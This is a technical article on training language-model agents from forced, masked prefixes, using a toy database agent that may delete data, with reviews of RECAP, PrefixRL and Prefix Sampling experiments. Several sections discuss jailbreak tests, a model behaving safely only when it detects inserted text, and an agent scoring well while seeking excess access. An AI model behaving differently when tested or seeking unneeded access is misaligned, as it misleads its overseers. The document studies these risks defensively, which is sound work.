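Masked training maximises $\eta_\mu$, with $\mu$ as the distribution of forced states.

They argue for restarts because $\eta_D$ barely responds to improvements in states that the policy seldom visits. In a two-state example, learning in one state makes the policy visit the other less. The second state's share of visits falls from 0.2 to as little as $10^{-7}$, and the reward plateaus for a very long time. Similarly, as the database agent learns to stay out, it practises stopping less and less, since the true gradient for "stop" shrinks in proportion to $p$.

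Restarts also bring a risk, because a policy can do well from $\mu$ and badly from $D$. Kakade and Langford bound the shortfall:

$$\eta_D(\pi^*) - \eta_D(\pi) \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\left\lVert \frac{d_{\pi^*,D}}{d_{\pi,\mu}} \right\rVert_\infty.$$

Here $\pi^*$ is an optimal policy, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by $\gamma < 1$. The quantity $\varepsilon$ bounds the average advantage that better actions could still gain in the states that training visits. The last factor is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the optimal policy visits a state from an ordinary start to how often training visits it.

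This ratio is infinite when training begins only inside the database, because every ordinary task begins with the decision whether to enter, and the training never reaches that decision. The bound then gives no guarantee, which is correct, since an agent that always enters and then stops has the highest possible $\eta_\mu$.

Kakade and Langford suggest mixing ordinary starts $D$ into the start distribution $\mu$, giving $\tilde\mu = (1-\beta)\mu + \beta D$. In the database example, if an agent could gain at most $\varepsilon$ per rollout on this mixture, its ordinary return is within $\varepsilon/\beta$ of the best possible. They warn that even with a mixture, an update can't always improve both objectives.

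They also advise choosing restart states that an optimal policy tends to visit. Training on danger states does the opposite, because the best database agent never enters them. A developer might still train on them because the deployed agent won't be optimal. It will sometimes enter danger states, and the developer may care a great deal about what it does there.

### When the best policy stays the same

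Setlur and colleagues call their method PrefixRL and prove that, under certain conditions, adding masked prefixes doesn't change which policy is best. Their objective adds the expected reward from $m$ prefixed versions of the problems to the ordinary objective:

$$J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) = J(\pi) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} V_\pi(s_{f_i}).$$

The theorem assumes that every prefix is the start of a correct solution, with reward 1, and that some policy $\pi^c$ in the policy class writes exactly those solutions with certainty. Under these assumptions, any policy that maximises $J_{\text{pre}}$ also maximises $J$.

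The proof is short. No reward exceeds 1, so $J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) + m$ for every policy. The policy $\pi^c$ solves every problem with and without a prefix, so it reaches $J^* + m$, where $J^*$ is the best possible value of $J$. A maximiser $\hat\pi$ of the combined objective must do at least as well:

$$J(\hat\pi) + m \;\ge\; J_{\text{pre}}(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; J_{\text{pre}}(\pi^c) = J^* + m.$$

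Subtracting $m$ gives $J(\hat\pi) \ge J^*$.

A forced entry into the database breaks the assumption, because no continuation after it can earn more than 0.5. With one such prefix, the best combined score is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The inequalities above then give $J(\hat\pi) + 1 \ge 1.5$, so $J(\hat\pi) \ge 0.5$. An agent that enters the database on every task and then stops would meet that bound.

A tighter upper limit repairs the argument. Instead of 1, take the highest expected reward that any policy can reach after the prefix, here 0.5. Every policy then satisfies $J_{\text{pre}}(\pi) \le J(\pi) + 0.5$. An agent that never enters, and would always stop if it did, reaches 1.5. A maximiser must therefore have $J(\hat\pi) \ge 1$. (With finite logits, a policy can only approach this optimum.)

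The prefixes thus don't need to come from correct solutions. The repaired proof needs one policy that does as well as possible both from the prompt and after every forced prefix. Such a policy exists if the policy can behave differently after every history; Kakade and Langford cite this as a well-known result for problems with finitely many states and actions. The objective also has to keep the ordinary term $J$, because without it nothing determines whether the agent enters.

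Under the ordinary objective, an agent that never enters the database has $J = 1$ whatever it would do inside. Adding a hazardous prefix, which forces the agent to start inside, selects the agents that would stop from among these equally good ones.

Some flawed prefixes don't reduce the reward once the policy recovers. Peng and colleagues base the reward on the final response, so a rollout that opens with inserted unsafe reasoning can still receive the full reward. Zhu and colleagues also use failed openings, and one of their ablations bears on the theorem's assumption. On mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model took 211 training steps to converge on ordinary, unprefixed problems without replay, 186 with successful openings only, and 110 with failed openings as well. Incorrect prefixes evidently didn't interfere with the ordinary objective there. But the batches also contained ordinary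 rollouts, and a wrong step in a mathematics problem usually does no lasting harm.

### When the policy has to compromise

A neural network uses the same weights in every state, so it may be unable to behave optimally in all of them. Kakade and Langford point out that within a restricted class of policies, the policy that maximises $\eta_\mu$ may perform poorly on $\eta_D$.

The database example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that a single number $w$ moves both logits equally, as it might if both "enter" and "stop" depended on the agent's readiness to depart from its usual script. The agent then has

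$$u = w - 6.91, \qquad v = w - 0.85,$$

which gives the familiar probabilities of 0.001 and 0.3 at $w = 0$. On ordinary tasks, a lower $w$ is always better, because it makes entry rarer. From inside the database, a higher $w$ is always better.

The sum of the two objectives is highest at $w \approx 3.88$. At that value, the agent stops 95.4% of the time once inside the database, but it enters the database on 4.6% of ordinary tasks, and its return on those tasks falls from 0.999 to 0.976. Training meant to make the agent safer inside the database therefore triples the chance that it deletes data on an ordinary task, from 0.07% to 0.2% (a 0.046 chance of entering times a 0.046 chance of not stopping).

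The opposite link would do no harm. If $w$ measured general caution, so that increasing it raised the "stop" logit and lowered the "enter" logit, both objectives would favour a higher $w$. A real network has billions of weights, so it can probably distinguish the two situations much better than a single number can. Still, the theorem doesn't rule out the network's behaviour in one state constraining its behaviour in another.

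### The path of training

Setlur and colleagues note that their objective produces different gradients from the ordinary one even when the two have the same optima. Training runs end long before reaching an optimum, so the difference in gradients affects the policy a developer gets.

With separate logits again, exact gradients and a learning rate of 1, the sum of the ordinary and forced-start objectives raises the chance of stopping from 0.3 to 0.9 in about 34 steps. It takes about 2,000 steps to halve the chance of entering, whereas the ordinary objective alone would take about 1,200. Learning to stop slows the fall in the chance of entering because entering lowers expected reward by 0.5 for an agent that reliably stops, compared with 0.85 for the untrained agent.

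However, PrefixRL's prefixes can greatly speed up training. Setlur and colleagues construct a worst case in which the chance of finding a reward by ordinary sampling shrinks exponentially with the length of the solution. Training from prefixes avoids this search by learning the last steps first and working back towards the start. Their general bound on the number of samples assumes that the prefixes follow an optimal policy, as correct solutions do, so it doesn't apply to forced entries.

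### What counts as length

The derivation does not determine the scale of the update, and training code often divides by length. GRPO originally divided by each output's own length. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for GRPO in its TRL library, describes two alternatives. DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, divides by the total length of all outputs, and another version divides by a constant.

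Suppose a rollout has 500 forced tokens, which are masked, and 500 tokens that the policy generated. If the code divides the summed loss by all 1,000 tokens, each of the policy's tokens gets half the weight it would get if the code divided by 500. Peng and colleagues avoid this by dividing by only the number of tokens they optimise.

If half of a rollout's tokens are forced and masked, dividing its loss by its full length halves its gradient. Adam's rescaling largely cancels this when every rollout has the same proportion of forced tokens. When a batch mixes forced and ordinary rollouts, the forced ones get half the weight they would otherwise have relative to the ordinary ones. Dividing by the total length of the batch instead weakens both kinds equally. For example, if one rollout has 500 forced and 500 sampled tokens and another has 500 sampled tokens, the divisor is 1,500 instead of 1,000,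 so the whole update shrinks by a third. A constant divisor doesn't change with the number of forced tokens.

Counting forced tokens can reduce GRPO's length bias, a side effect that a developer might welcome. With recoveries of 100 tokens and deletions of 300, as before, GRPO's original rule gives each token of a recovery three times the weight of each token of a deletion. Including 500 forced tokens in the count raises the divisors to 600 and 800, and the ratio falls to 1.33. Removing the length bias directly would be cleaner.

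A developer can check any framework with a small test that adds masked tokens and compares the gradient before and after. The added tokens must leave the continuation and its probabilities unchanged, so the test could use, for instance, a stub model that ignores them. If the gradient changes, the code is counting masked tokens.

### Which rollouts share a baseline

A poorly chosen baseline adds noise even when it leaves the masked gradient correct on average. If the baseline is 0.15, the expected return after a forced entry, a single rollout's contribution to the "stop" gradient has a variance of 0.0084. The variance rises to 0.088 with a baseline of 0.999, taken from ordinary rollouts of the same prompt. The average contribution is 0.105 in both cases, but estimating it to the same precision takes about ten times as many rollouts with the second baseline.

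verl, an open-source training library, groups rollouts by an index and subtracts the mean reward of each group. If forced and ordinary rollouts of one task have the same index, they share a baseline, with the effects of mixed groups already described. Each distinct prefix therefore needs its own index and several rollouts. If a group has only one rollout, the code sets the mean to 0 and uses the raw reward as the advantage, without raising an error.

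### KL penalties on forced tokens

Many developers add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before training. TRL estimates the penalty for each token as

$$k = \rho - \log \rho - 1, \qquad \rho = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta},$$

and multiplies it by a coefficient $\beta_{\text{KL}}$. Hugging Face set this coefficient to zero by default. The documented formula puts the penalty inside each token's loss, so a mask over that loss removes it together with the advantage term.

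If the code computes the penalty separately over the whole output, the penalty can still act on forced tokens. It then pushes each forced token's log-probability with strength $\beta_{\text{KL}}(\rho - 1)$. Suppose the reference model enters the database with probability 0.001 and training has lowered this to 0.0001. Then $\rho = 10$, and with $\beta_{\text{KL}} = 0.01$ every forced rollout pushes the "enter" logit up by 0.09. At that probability, the reward pushes the logit down by only 0.000085 per ordinary rollout, so the penalty would undo what the agent had learned about staying out of the database.

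If the chance of entering had risen above 0.001 instead, the same penalty would push it down. A developer could use the penalty deliberately to prevent entry from becoming more likely as the model trains on recoveries. The objective would then include a term for the forced token, so the token would no longer be fully masked.

### Where the critic restarts

PPO uses its value network, or critic, to give different tokens different advantages. The usual method, generalised advantage estimation, works backwards through the rollout, comparing the critic's value before and after each token and adding a decaying share of the later differences.

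In verl's code, this calculation skips masked tokens. For the policy's last token before a masked block, it compares the value before that token with the value after the block. This makes sense for a tool output, since the policy's query caused it. But if the masked block is a forced action, the policy's preceding token gets credit or blame for something the developer did.

Suppose the agent reads a log, the developer then forces "enter", and the agent continues. The critic's value falls from 0.999 to 0.15. Without discounting, the code attributes the whole drop of about 0.85 to reading the log, even though the forced token is masked. It also attributes part of the drop to earlier tokens. A forced prefix at the start of the output avoids this problem because the policy has written nothing before it.

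A group baseline can cause a similar error, because verl's GRPO code gives the same advantage to every unmasked token in the rollout, including any that precede the forced action. Zhu and colleagues mask all the model's tokens before the point where the current policy takes over, which makes the gradient match the forced-start objective exactly. To also train on the earlier tokens, a developer should give them an advantage that doesn't depend on what happened after the forcing.

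PyTorch's documentation for a clipped policy loss requires the loss and the advantage calculation to use the same masking strategy so that their arrays have the same shape. When some actions are forced, the advantage calculation must also account for where the policy's own decisions begin.

Standard masks may not identify forced tokens. verl's *Agent Loop* defines the mask as 1 for tokens that the model generated and 0 for tool responses. verl's *Multi-turn Rollout Support* describes finding the model's tokens by comparing the conversation before and after each new assistant message. If a developer writes part of an assistant message, a mask built from message roles alone will include the forced text in the loss, so the developer has to set the mask to 0 for those tokens.

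### How masked text still affects the weights

A masked token stays in the context. After a forced "enter", the policy needs that word in its input because it indicates that the policy is inside the database. Deleting the word would remove the situation the developer wanted to train on.

In a transformer, each position computes a series of internal vectors, and later positions read them through attention. The loss on "stop" therefore depends on the vectors computed at "enter", and its gradient passes through those vectors to the weights that produced them. Masking "enter" removes only the term $\log \pi_\theta(\text{enter} \mid x)$, which directly trains the model to predict that word.

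A developer could block this route by treating the prefix's internal vectors as constants. The update would still change the weights, because the model also uses the weights to compute the continuation. The same weights determine the probability of "enter" when the agent later receives an ordinary prompt.

For a small step of size $\eta$, the masked update $g$ changes that probability by approximately

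$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\text{enter} \mid x) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\text{enter} \mid x) \cdot g.$$

The product is zero when the two decisions have separate logits, as in the original example, but it can have either sign when they share weights. If $w$ represents readiness to depart from the script, a masked step with $\eta = 1$ raises the chance of entering from 0.001 to 0.00111. If $w$ represents general caution, the same step lowers it to 0.0009. The reward, mask and forced text are the same in both cases, so whether training the model to stop makes entry rarer or more common depends only on how the model represents the two decisions.

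## Does training behind a masked prefix change behaviour without the prefix?

Three research groups have trained language models behind masked prefixes and then tested them without any. One used unsafe reasoning as the prefix, one used the openings of correct mathematics solutions, and one replayed the first steps of a coding agent. In each case, the training either improved behaviour without the prefix or reached the same score sooner. The tests covered refusals, mathematics and programming, so they don't show how often a trained agent would enter a danger state on its own.

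### Unsafe reasoning as a prefix

Peng and colleagues used their method, RECAP, to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. DeepSeek had already trained both to reason, using the output of its larger model R1. The 5,000 training prompts were 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that cautious models tend to refuse, and 3,000 mathematics problems. On half of the safety prompts, the policy had to continue from 500 words of flawed reasoning by a 7-billion-parameter model. They trained a comparison model on the same prompts with DAPO and no prefixes.

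The figures are the percentage of answers that a judge model rated safe, averaged over three runs.

| Test | 8B, DAPO | 8B, RECAP | 14B, DAPO | 14B, RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open harmful requests, unsafe prefix | 79.23 | 98.70 | 80.51 | 98.08 |
| Open harmful requests, no prefix | 96.81 | 99.68 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Disguised requests (WildJailbreak), no prefix | 72.90 | 88.75 | 77.60 | 91.65 |
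| Disguised requests (Fortress), no prefix | 68.86 | 86.84 | 67.85 | 80.17 |

Tests with an unsafe prefix resemble the training, so the gain of 18 to 19 points mainly confirms that the policy learned what the masked objective rewards. The tests without a prefix measure transfer. DAPO alone made the models refuse nearly every openly harmful request, which left little room for improvement. On disguised requests, RECAP gained 12 to 18 points. The 8-billion-parameter model also helped with more harmless requests that sound dangerous (91.87% on the XSTest benchmark, against 78.00% after DAPO), so its gain didn't come from refusing everything.

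Early in training, DAPO scored higher than RECAP on unprefixed prompts, and RECAP overtook it only later, so a short run could lead to the opposite conclusion about transfer. The delay makes sense if prefixes give the policy less practice at starting an answer by itself.

Peng and colleagues also tested the models against stronger attacks on their reasoning and against kinds of disguised request not seen in training. The RECAP models remained safer than the DAPO models in all these tests. On five unfamiliar attacks, the 8-billion-parameter RECAP model led by 17 to 27 points.

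### Which prefixes helped

The ablations varied how many prompts had a prefix, how long the prefixes were and where they came from. They used the 8-billion-parameter model and the 2,000 safety prompts, with prefixes only on the harmful ones.

Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts that carried a prefix from a quarter to all, and chose half as the best compromise between safety and helpfulness. When all of them carried one, the policy was worse at beginning safe reasoning by itself than when only some did. This is the risk of training only from forced states, because the loss does not cover the first decision. Yet even this policy scored higher than DAPO on the disguised requests, which carry no prefix. It had never practised answering a harmful request from the start, so any gain there must have come through shared weights. This result is probably RECAP's clearest evidence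 of transfer, because in the main comparison half of the safety prompts had no prefix.

Between 100 and 500 words, longer prefixes generally made the policy safer without making it less helpful. At 700 words, its safety and helpfulness scores both fell. Peng and colleagues suggest that the policy then relies too heavily on the inserted text.

Training with safe prefixes did considerably worse than training without prefixes. The responses to harmful prompts began with another model's safe reasoning, and the policy was rewarded for continuing it safely. Even models without this training tend to follow such an opening. For example, 200 words of reasoning from a safer 32-billion-parameter model raised the untrained Llama's safety score from 57.83 to 71.24. Because the masked prefix already contains the important decision, the policy has little left to learn. Similarly, forcing "stay out" on every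 task in the database example and then rewarding the agent for finishing its maintenance would produce high scores without teaching the agent whether to enter.

### Correct solutions as a prefix

Correct prefixes helped a great deal in mathematics. Setlur and colleagues chose 1,000 problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had essentially no chance of solving even in 512 attempts. They took one correct solution to each problem and made three prefixes from it by cutting it at random points between 40% and 80% of its length. PrefixRL trained on these 3,000 prefixed problems and the 1,000 originals.

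The strongest competing method imitated the same correct solutions and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. PrefixRL reached the same accuracy on the unprefixed training problems with about half as much computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. With equal computation, its final accuracy was 45 percentage points higher for the Llama model and 30 points higher for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy also improved on problems outside the training set. The Llama model's first-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and from 29.2% to 49.4% on HMMT 2025, another competition.

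Those runs included the original, unprefixed problems, so they don't by themselves show that training on prefixed problems improves accuracy on unprefixed ones. Setlur and colleagues therefore also trained on prefixed problems alone and measured accuracy at every prefix length, including zero. Accuracy rose first at about the lengths used in training, then at shorter ones, and eventually on the unprefixed problems, which they call back-generalisation. When training used only very long prefixes, accuracy on unprefixed problems took much longer to improve, but the gain was measurable after 800 steps.

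Correct mathematics prefixes probably helped, while safe-reasoning prefixes hurt, because the opening of a hard solution still leaves hard work to do. Setlur and colleagues chose prefix lengths from which the untrained model had a reasonable chance of success, so some continuations succeeded and others failed. Safe reasoning about a harmful request nearly settles the answer, and a group in which every rollout earns the same reward gives no gradient. Whether the prefix is correct seems to matter less than whether the policy can still fail after it.

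### Does the policy copy the prefix?

Masking would offer little protection against hazardous text if a policy learned whatever text was in its context. Setlur and colleagues examined this by training a policy on prefixes from a single solution to one hard problem and counting how often particular methods appeared in its answers.

More than half of the masked prefixes for one problem referred to the Erdős–Gallai theorem. At first, the policy used the theorem in about 90% of its continuations. That share fell steadily during training, although the prefixes stayed the same, while an approach based on a theorem of Dirichlet, which had appeared in fewer than 2% of continuations, became more common. The policy's answers to the problem without a prefix changed in the same way, even in their early parts, where no training had taken place.

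This result is encouraging for a developer who trains on hazardous prefixes, but it rests on keyword counts for two mathematics problems. In addition, the policy could use or abandon the theorem after the prefix ended, so its continuations gave it direct practice in not using the theorem.

A further experiment suggests that transfer depends on how closely the prefix and the task are related. Setlur and colleagues placed one hard problem and its full solution in the context and trained the policy to solve another. When both problems could be solved with the same strategy, the policy solved the trained problem within four attempts 63% of the time and the context problem 60% of the time, even though no reward had depended on the context problem. Ordinary training on the trained problem alone reached only 18% on that problem and transferred little to the other. When the problems were unrelated,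 the extra context made almost no difference.

### A coding agent's own steps

Zhu and colleagues tested masked prefixes on agents that fix bugs in software projects. Their method, Prefix Sampling, starts some attempts from the opening of an earlier attempt by the same agent, using successful attempts for hard tasks and failed attempts for easy ones. The training code replays the recorded actions in the agent's environment. The training batch also includes ordinary attempts without a prefix.

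The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming tasks, which the agents attempted from the beginning.

| Model | Best score, ordinary training | Best score, Prefix Sampling | Steps to the ordinary best | Hours to the ordinary best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 27.4% | 29.5% | 300 → 170 | 133 → 66 |
| Qwen3-32B | 42.6% | 42.2% | 410 → 290 | 268 → 173 |

The larger agent learned faster but did not end up better. The smaller one finished two points ahead, a modest gap given that Zhu and colleagues evaluated each saved model eight times but did not repeat the training. Some of the hours were saved because replaying recorded actions is quicker than generating new ones, not because of learning. Still, the results show that an agent can spend many of its rollouts behind masked prefixes without losing ability on tasks that it starts by itself.

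In the ablation on mathematics problems, dropping the failed openings cut the speed-up over training without prefixes from 1.92 times to 1.13 times. It also reduced the number of groups with mixed rewards from 80.2 per step to 71.9, against 66.0 without any prefixes, so the policy lost usable gradient as well as practice in recovering from mistakes. The smaller speed-up therefore doesn't show that this practice is especially valuable.

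The number of usable groups can't fully explain the speed-up. A version that always replayed half of the recorded attempt had more of them, 85.1 per step, but its speed-up was only 1.61. Adjusting the prefix length to keep the pass rate near 50% evidently also helped. The ablation didn't include coding agents, so it doesn't show how much failed openings matter for them.

### The effect of the mask itself

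All three methods mask the prefix, but their main comparisons don't isolate the effect of the mask. Isolating it would take two models trained from the same prefixes, one with the prefix in the loss and one without. The baselines for RECAP and Prefix Sampling have no prefixes. Setlur and colleagues compared PrefixRL with methods that learn from the text of the correct solutions, including imitation, importance-weighted reinforcement learning and LUFFY. Those methods train on whole solutions, whereas PrefixRL continues from their openings, so the approaches differ in more than the mask.

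An unmasked version might not have behaved very differently. In each method, the rollouts in a prefixed group share the same opening, and their advantages sum to zero. The gradients on the opening then cancel, as they do when ten database rollouts all begin with a forced "enter". The cancellation also holds for the baseline that Zhu and colleagues use, which compares each rollout with the mean of the other seven. If $k$ of eight succeed, the successes have an advantage of $(8-k)/7$ each and the failures $-k/7$, so the total is

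$$k \cdot \frac{8-k}{7} - (8-k)\cdot\frac{k}{7} = 0.$$

Weighting rollouts unequally by length, or making several updates on one batch, would leave some gradient on the prefix, which masking removes. But the large gains in these experiments probably come from where the rollouts start, so they are evidence for training from forced states and only weak evidence that masking is better than other ways of handling the forced tokens.

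### A second test of RECAP

In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) retrained models with RECAP's reward, once with unsafe prefixes on half of the prompts and once without prefixes, keeping all other settings the same. They measured how safe the answers were and how often the model, in a sentence of its reasoning, recognised the request as harmful and refused or changed course for that reason. The figures are percentages.

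| Test | 8B, trained without prefixes | 8B, trained with prefixes | 14B, trained without prefixes | 14B, trained with prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prefix: reasoning recognises harm | 51.8 | 57.8 | 53.7 | 70.9 |
| Unsafe prefix: safe answer | 99.8 | 99.4 | 92.7 | 99.0 |
| No prefix: reasoning recognises harm | 75.2 | 71.0 | 81.6 | 75.8 |
| No prefix: safe answer | 99.2 | 98.8 | 96.6 | 96.6 |

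Training with prefixes made the models recognise harm more often behind a prefix and less often without one. The safety of unprefixed answers hardly changed. A four-point drop in recognition on 500 test requests could be chance, but the same pattern was stronger with SARA, a method from the same paper that also rewards safe reasoning. Adding prefixes to SARA training lowered the rate of recognising harm without a prefix from 89.0% to 72.8% for the smaller model and from 90.2% to 80.4% for the larger one.

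This conflicts with what Peng and colleagues found. In their tests on WildJailbreak, with no prefix, the model stopped to reconsider its reasoning in 74.2% of cases after RECAP and in 43.9% after DAPO. One would expect the two measures to rise and fall together, although a model can reconsider without naming the harm.

Differences in training may explain much of the conflict. Zhou and colleagues used only 2,000 prompts, in about 63 batches of 32, with four rollouts per prompt compared with sixteen in the original. They trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, and their prefixes were much shorter. RECAP's unprefixed advantage appeared only after DAPO had led for a while, so a run this short may have ended too early to show it. Zhou and colleagues' models without prefix training also gave safe answers to at least 96.6% of the unprefixed requests, which left almost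 no room for improvement.

It is unclear whether Zhou and colleagues masked the prefixes. If all four rollouts of a prompt shared a prefix, most of the prefix's gradient would have cancelled even without masking, because the loss was averaged over all tokens. More importantly, training can improve results behind a prefix while worsening them elsewhere, and a developer who tested only with prefixes would have judged this training a success.

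### Recognising foreign text

One explanation for such a split is that the policy can distinguish an inserted opening from its own writing. Every prefix in RECAP favours the wrong response, either helping with a harmful request or refusing a harmless one. A policy that could recognise inserted text would therefore get full reward by always doing the opposite of what that text suggests. That rule would apply only to inserted text, so it would not help when the policy made the same mistake in its own words.

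RECAP's tests with prefixes from different models only partly address this. The evaluation prefixes came from a smaller model than the training prefixes, and the policy still recovered. Peng and colleagues also trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on prefixes from a small Llama model. It scored 89.88 on WildJailbreak, almost the same as with prefixes from a Qwen-based model (90.65) and well above DAPO (80.72). These results make it unlikely that the policy memorised one model's style. But all the prefixes came from other models, so a policy that could detect any unfamiliar text would also pass the prefixed tests.

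Recognition of foreign text can't account for all of RECAP's effect, because RECAP also improved the answers to disguised requests by 12 to 18 points when there was no prefix to recognise. When an unsafe prefix was present, 69% of the first signs of reconsideration came after the first quarter of the policy's own reasoning. This suggests that the policy often follows the unsafe line for a while before turning back, although it could also have noticed the foreign text early and acted on it late. Recognition may still account for some of the large gain behind prefixes, and the results of Zhou and colleagues are consistent with that.

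In their mathematics experiments, Setlur and colleagues trained the Llama model with openings from Qwen's solutions and found them about as effective as openings from Llama's own, both on the training problems without a prefix and on AIME. Using another model's text evidently doesn't prevent transfer. However, those openings were correct, so the policy had no incentive to treat Qwen's text as likely to be wrong. Zhu and colleagues used openings that the agent had written during training, including failed ones, so the style gave the agent little reason to treat them differently.

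A direct test would be to give a policy trained with RECAP a prefix of correct reasoning from another model. The policy should still follow that reasoning if it has learned to judge the content, but abandon it if it has learned to distrust inserted text.

### From recovery to entry

RECAP's training transfers between two cases of the same decision. The policy must choose whether to help with a harmful request, either after 500 words of unsafe reasoning or without a prefix. The database agent faces two different decisions. After a forced entry, it learns whether to stop or delete data, but in an ordinary task it must first decide whether to enter. The results on refusals and mathematics do not establish that learning to make the first decision improves the second.

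Transfer seems more likely if the agent meets the entry decision again after the forced tokens. Setlur and colleagues suggest that back-generalisation may occur because the model, while continuing from a prefix, backtracks to states close to those it would visit without one. In the database example, suppose that an agent that stops goes back to the start of its task and chooses again whether to enter, and that a second entry costs the same 0.85 as the first. A forced rollout reaches this choice with probability 0.3, so its average push on the entry logit is

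$$0.3 \times (-0.00085) \approx -0.00025.$$

That is about a third of the push from an ordinary rollout. In the original example, the task ends once the agent stops, and the push is zero.

Foreign text adds a second uncertainty. If training raises the chance of stopping after a forced entry from 0.3 to 0.95, the average return behind the prefix rises from 0.15 to 0.475, whatever happens on ordinary tasks. The number of deletions depends on two things that this return doesn't measure.

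| On ordinary tasks after training | Chance of entering | Chance of stopping once inside | Deletions per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 0.001 | 0.30 | 700 |
| The agent also stops after its own entries | 0.001 | 0.95 | 50 |
| It also stops, but enters twice as often | 0.002 | 0.95 | 100 |
| It stops only after forced entries, and enters twice as often | 0.002 | 0.30 | 1,400 |

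If the recovery carries over, the agent would have to enter fourteen times as often before deletions returned to their old level. Otherwise, every additional entry increases deletions.

Prefix Sampling is the only one of these experiments that trained agents, and it doesn't resolve either uncertainty. Its failed openings lead to unsolved programming tasks, not to dangerous access. Its score counts solved tasks, so an agent could score higher while asking for more access than it needs.

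Measuring how often the agent enters these states unaided, and how often it then stops, takes many ordinary rollouts. Ten thousand would contain about ten unaided entries, enough to distinguish an agent that stops 95% of the time from one that stops 30% of the time. Detecting a doubling of the entry rate takes more. For an 80% chance of finding it at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need about 24,000 rollouts before training and another 24,000 afterwards. A developer can estimate the stopping rate with less compute by saving the few states that the agent entered unaided and restarting from them, but must still measure the entry rate on tasks that the agent begins without a prefix.

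## Can importance weights recover the original objective?

Masking the loss on forced tokens trains what the agent does inside the database but doesn't ensure that its ordinary behaviour improves. With importance weights, a developer can train on forced rollouts and still improve the agent's ordinary behaviour. The weights can match the original objective exactly, but a forced recovery then has no more influence than it would in ordinary training, where it hardly ever happens.

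### The weight of a rollout

The method is much older than language models. Precup, Sutton and Singh (2000), in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, wanted to estimate how well one policy would do from episodes that another policy had generated. They started from a classical identity. For any quantity $f$ that depends on the rollout,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim b}\big[w(\tau) f(\tau)\big] = \sum_\tau b(\tau)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{b(\tau)}\, f(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[f(\tau)\big], \qquad w(\tau) = \prod_t r_t.$$

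The weight $w$ is the product of the importance ratios of all the tokens. Tool outputs have the same probability under both distributions, so their probabilities cancel. If $f$ is a rollout's contribution to the policy gradient, the weighted average of $f$ is the true gradient.

Precup and colleagues saw that the full product is often wasteful. A reward that arrives halfway through an episode can't depend on later actions, so it needs only the ratios up to that point. They proved that this per-decision estimator has the same expected value as the original. The gradient for a single token allows a similar saving. For the token at step $t$, the weight splits into three factors:

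$$w(\tau) = \Big(\prod_{j<t} r_j\Big) \cdot r_t \cdot \Big(\prod_{j>t} r_j\Big).$$

The first factor is the prefix ratio and the middle factor is the token's own ratio. The last factor averages 1 regardless of what came before it, so it adds noise without correcting anything. Zhang and colleagues prove that dropping the last factor leaves the gradient correct on average if the advantage depends only on the text so far and the token itself.

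An advantage computed from the final reward of a sampled rollout doesn't meet that condition, because the reward also depends on later tokens. Suppose the agent reads a log, and the developer then forces "enter" in half of the rollouts. The average return after reading the log is 0.575, even though every ratio up to that point is 1. The average returns to 0.999 only when each return is weighted by the ratio of the later "enter" or "stay out". Tokens before a forced one therefore need the full product of ratios, but tokens after it don't, because the current policy sampled the rest of the rollout and those ratios are all 1.

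### Weights in the database example

If the developer forces "enter" in every rollout, its ratio of 0.001 is also the prefix ratio of everything the agent does next. The gradient for "stop" over forced rollouts is 0.105. Multiplying this gradient by 0.001 gives the true value, 0.000105.

The entry decision is harder to recover because the data contain no rollout that stays out. This violates the support condition, which requires $b(a \mid s) > 0$ wherever $\pi_\theta(a \mid s) > 0$. The condition still holds inside the database, where both "stop" and "delete" remain possible. Without support, the average estimate for "enter" depends on the baseline, which it normally does not. With the raw reward, the estimate is +0.00015, which would make entering more likely. With the forced group's own mean of 0.15 as the baseline, it is zero. With the value of the start, 0.99915, it is −0.000848, or 99.9%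 of the true gradient. The start value works because it includes how well the agent does when it stays out, which is missing from the forced rollouts.

Forcing only half of the rollouts satisfies the support condition. The agent also enters unaided in a thousandth of the free ones, so $b(\text{enter})$ is 0.5005 and $b(\text{stay out})$ is 0.4995. The ratios are

$$r_{\text{enter}} = \frac{0.001}{0.5005} \approx 0.002, \qquad r_{\text{stay out}} = \frac{0.999}{0.4995} = 2.$$

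Both gradients are now exactly right with any fixed baseline. The ratio depends on the token, not on whether the rollout was forced, so a free rollout that happens to enter also gets a weight of 0.002. If the code instead gave every free rollout a weight of 1 and every forced one 0.001, with the batch mean of 0.575 as the baseline, the gradient for "enter" would be a quarter too small.

### A precise gradient that is still small

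A thousand forced rollouts, each with a weight of 0.001, change the probability of "stop" about as much as a thousand ordinary rollouts, only one of which would enter the state. The correction therefore removes the amplification that the developer wanted from forcing the state.

Importance weighting keeps the precision gained by forcing. With a baseline of 0.15 inside the database, estimating the "stop" gradient with a standard error of 10% takes about 176,000 ordinary rollouts but only 76 weighted forced ones. Importance sampling is classically used this way for rare events, and it makes sense if the aim is to measure the ordinary gradient.

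Importance weighting is much less useful for teaching the agent to stop. If training follows the exact ordinary gradients, the chance of entering falls to about one in four trillion before the chance of stopping rises from 0.3 to 0.9. This is correct for the original objective, because stopping hardly matters if the agent almost never enters. But if a developer forced the state because the deployed agent might enter anyway, the weights would keep the agent from learning what the developer wanted to teach it.

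Some common techniques restore some or all of the amplification, perhaps without the developer noticing. Weighted importance sampling, which Precup and colleagues also describe, divides by the sum of the weights, which reduces noise but adds some bias. If every rollout in the batch has a weight of 0.001, this division cancels the factor completely. Adam's rescaling has a similar effect on a batch of forced rollouts.

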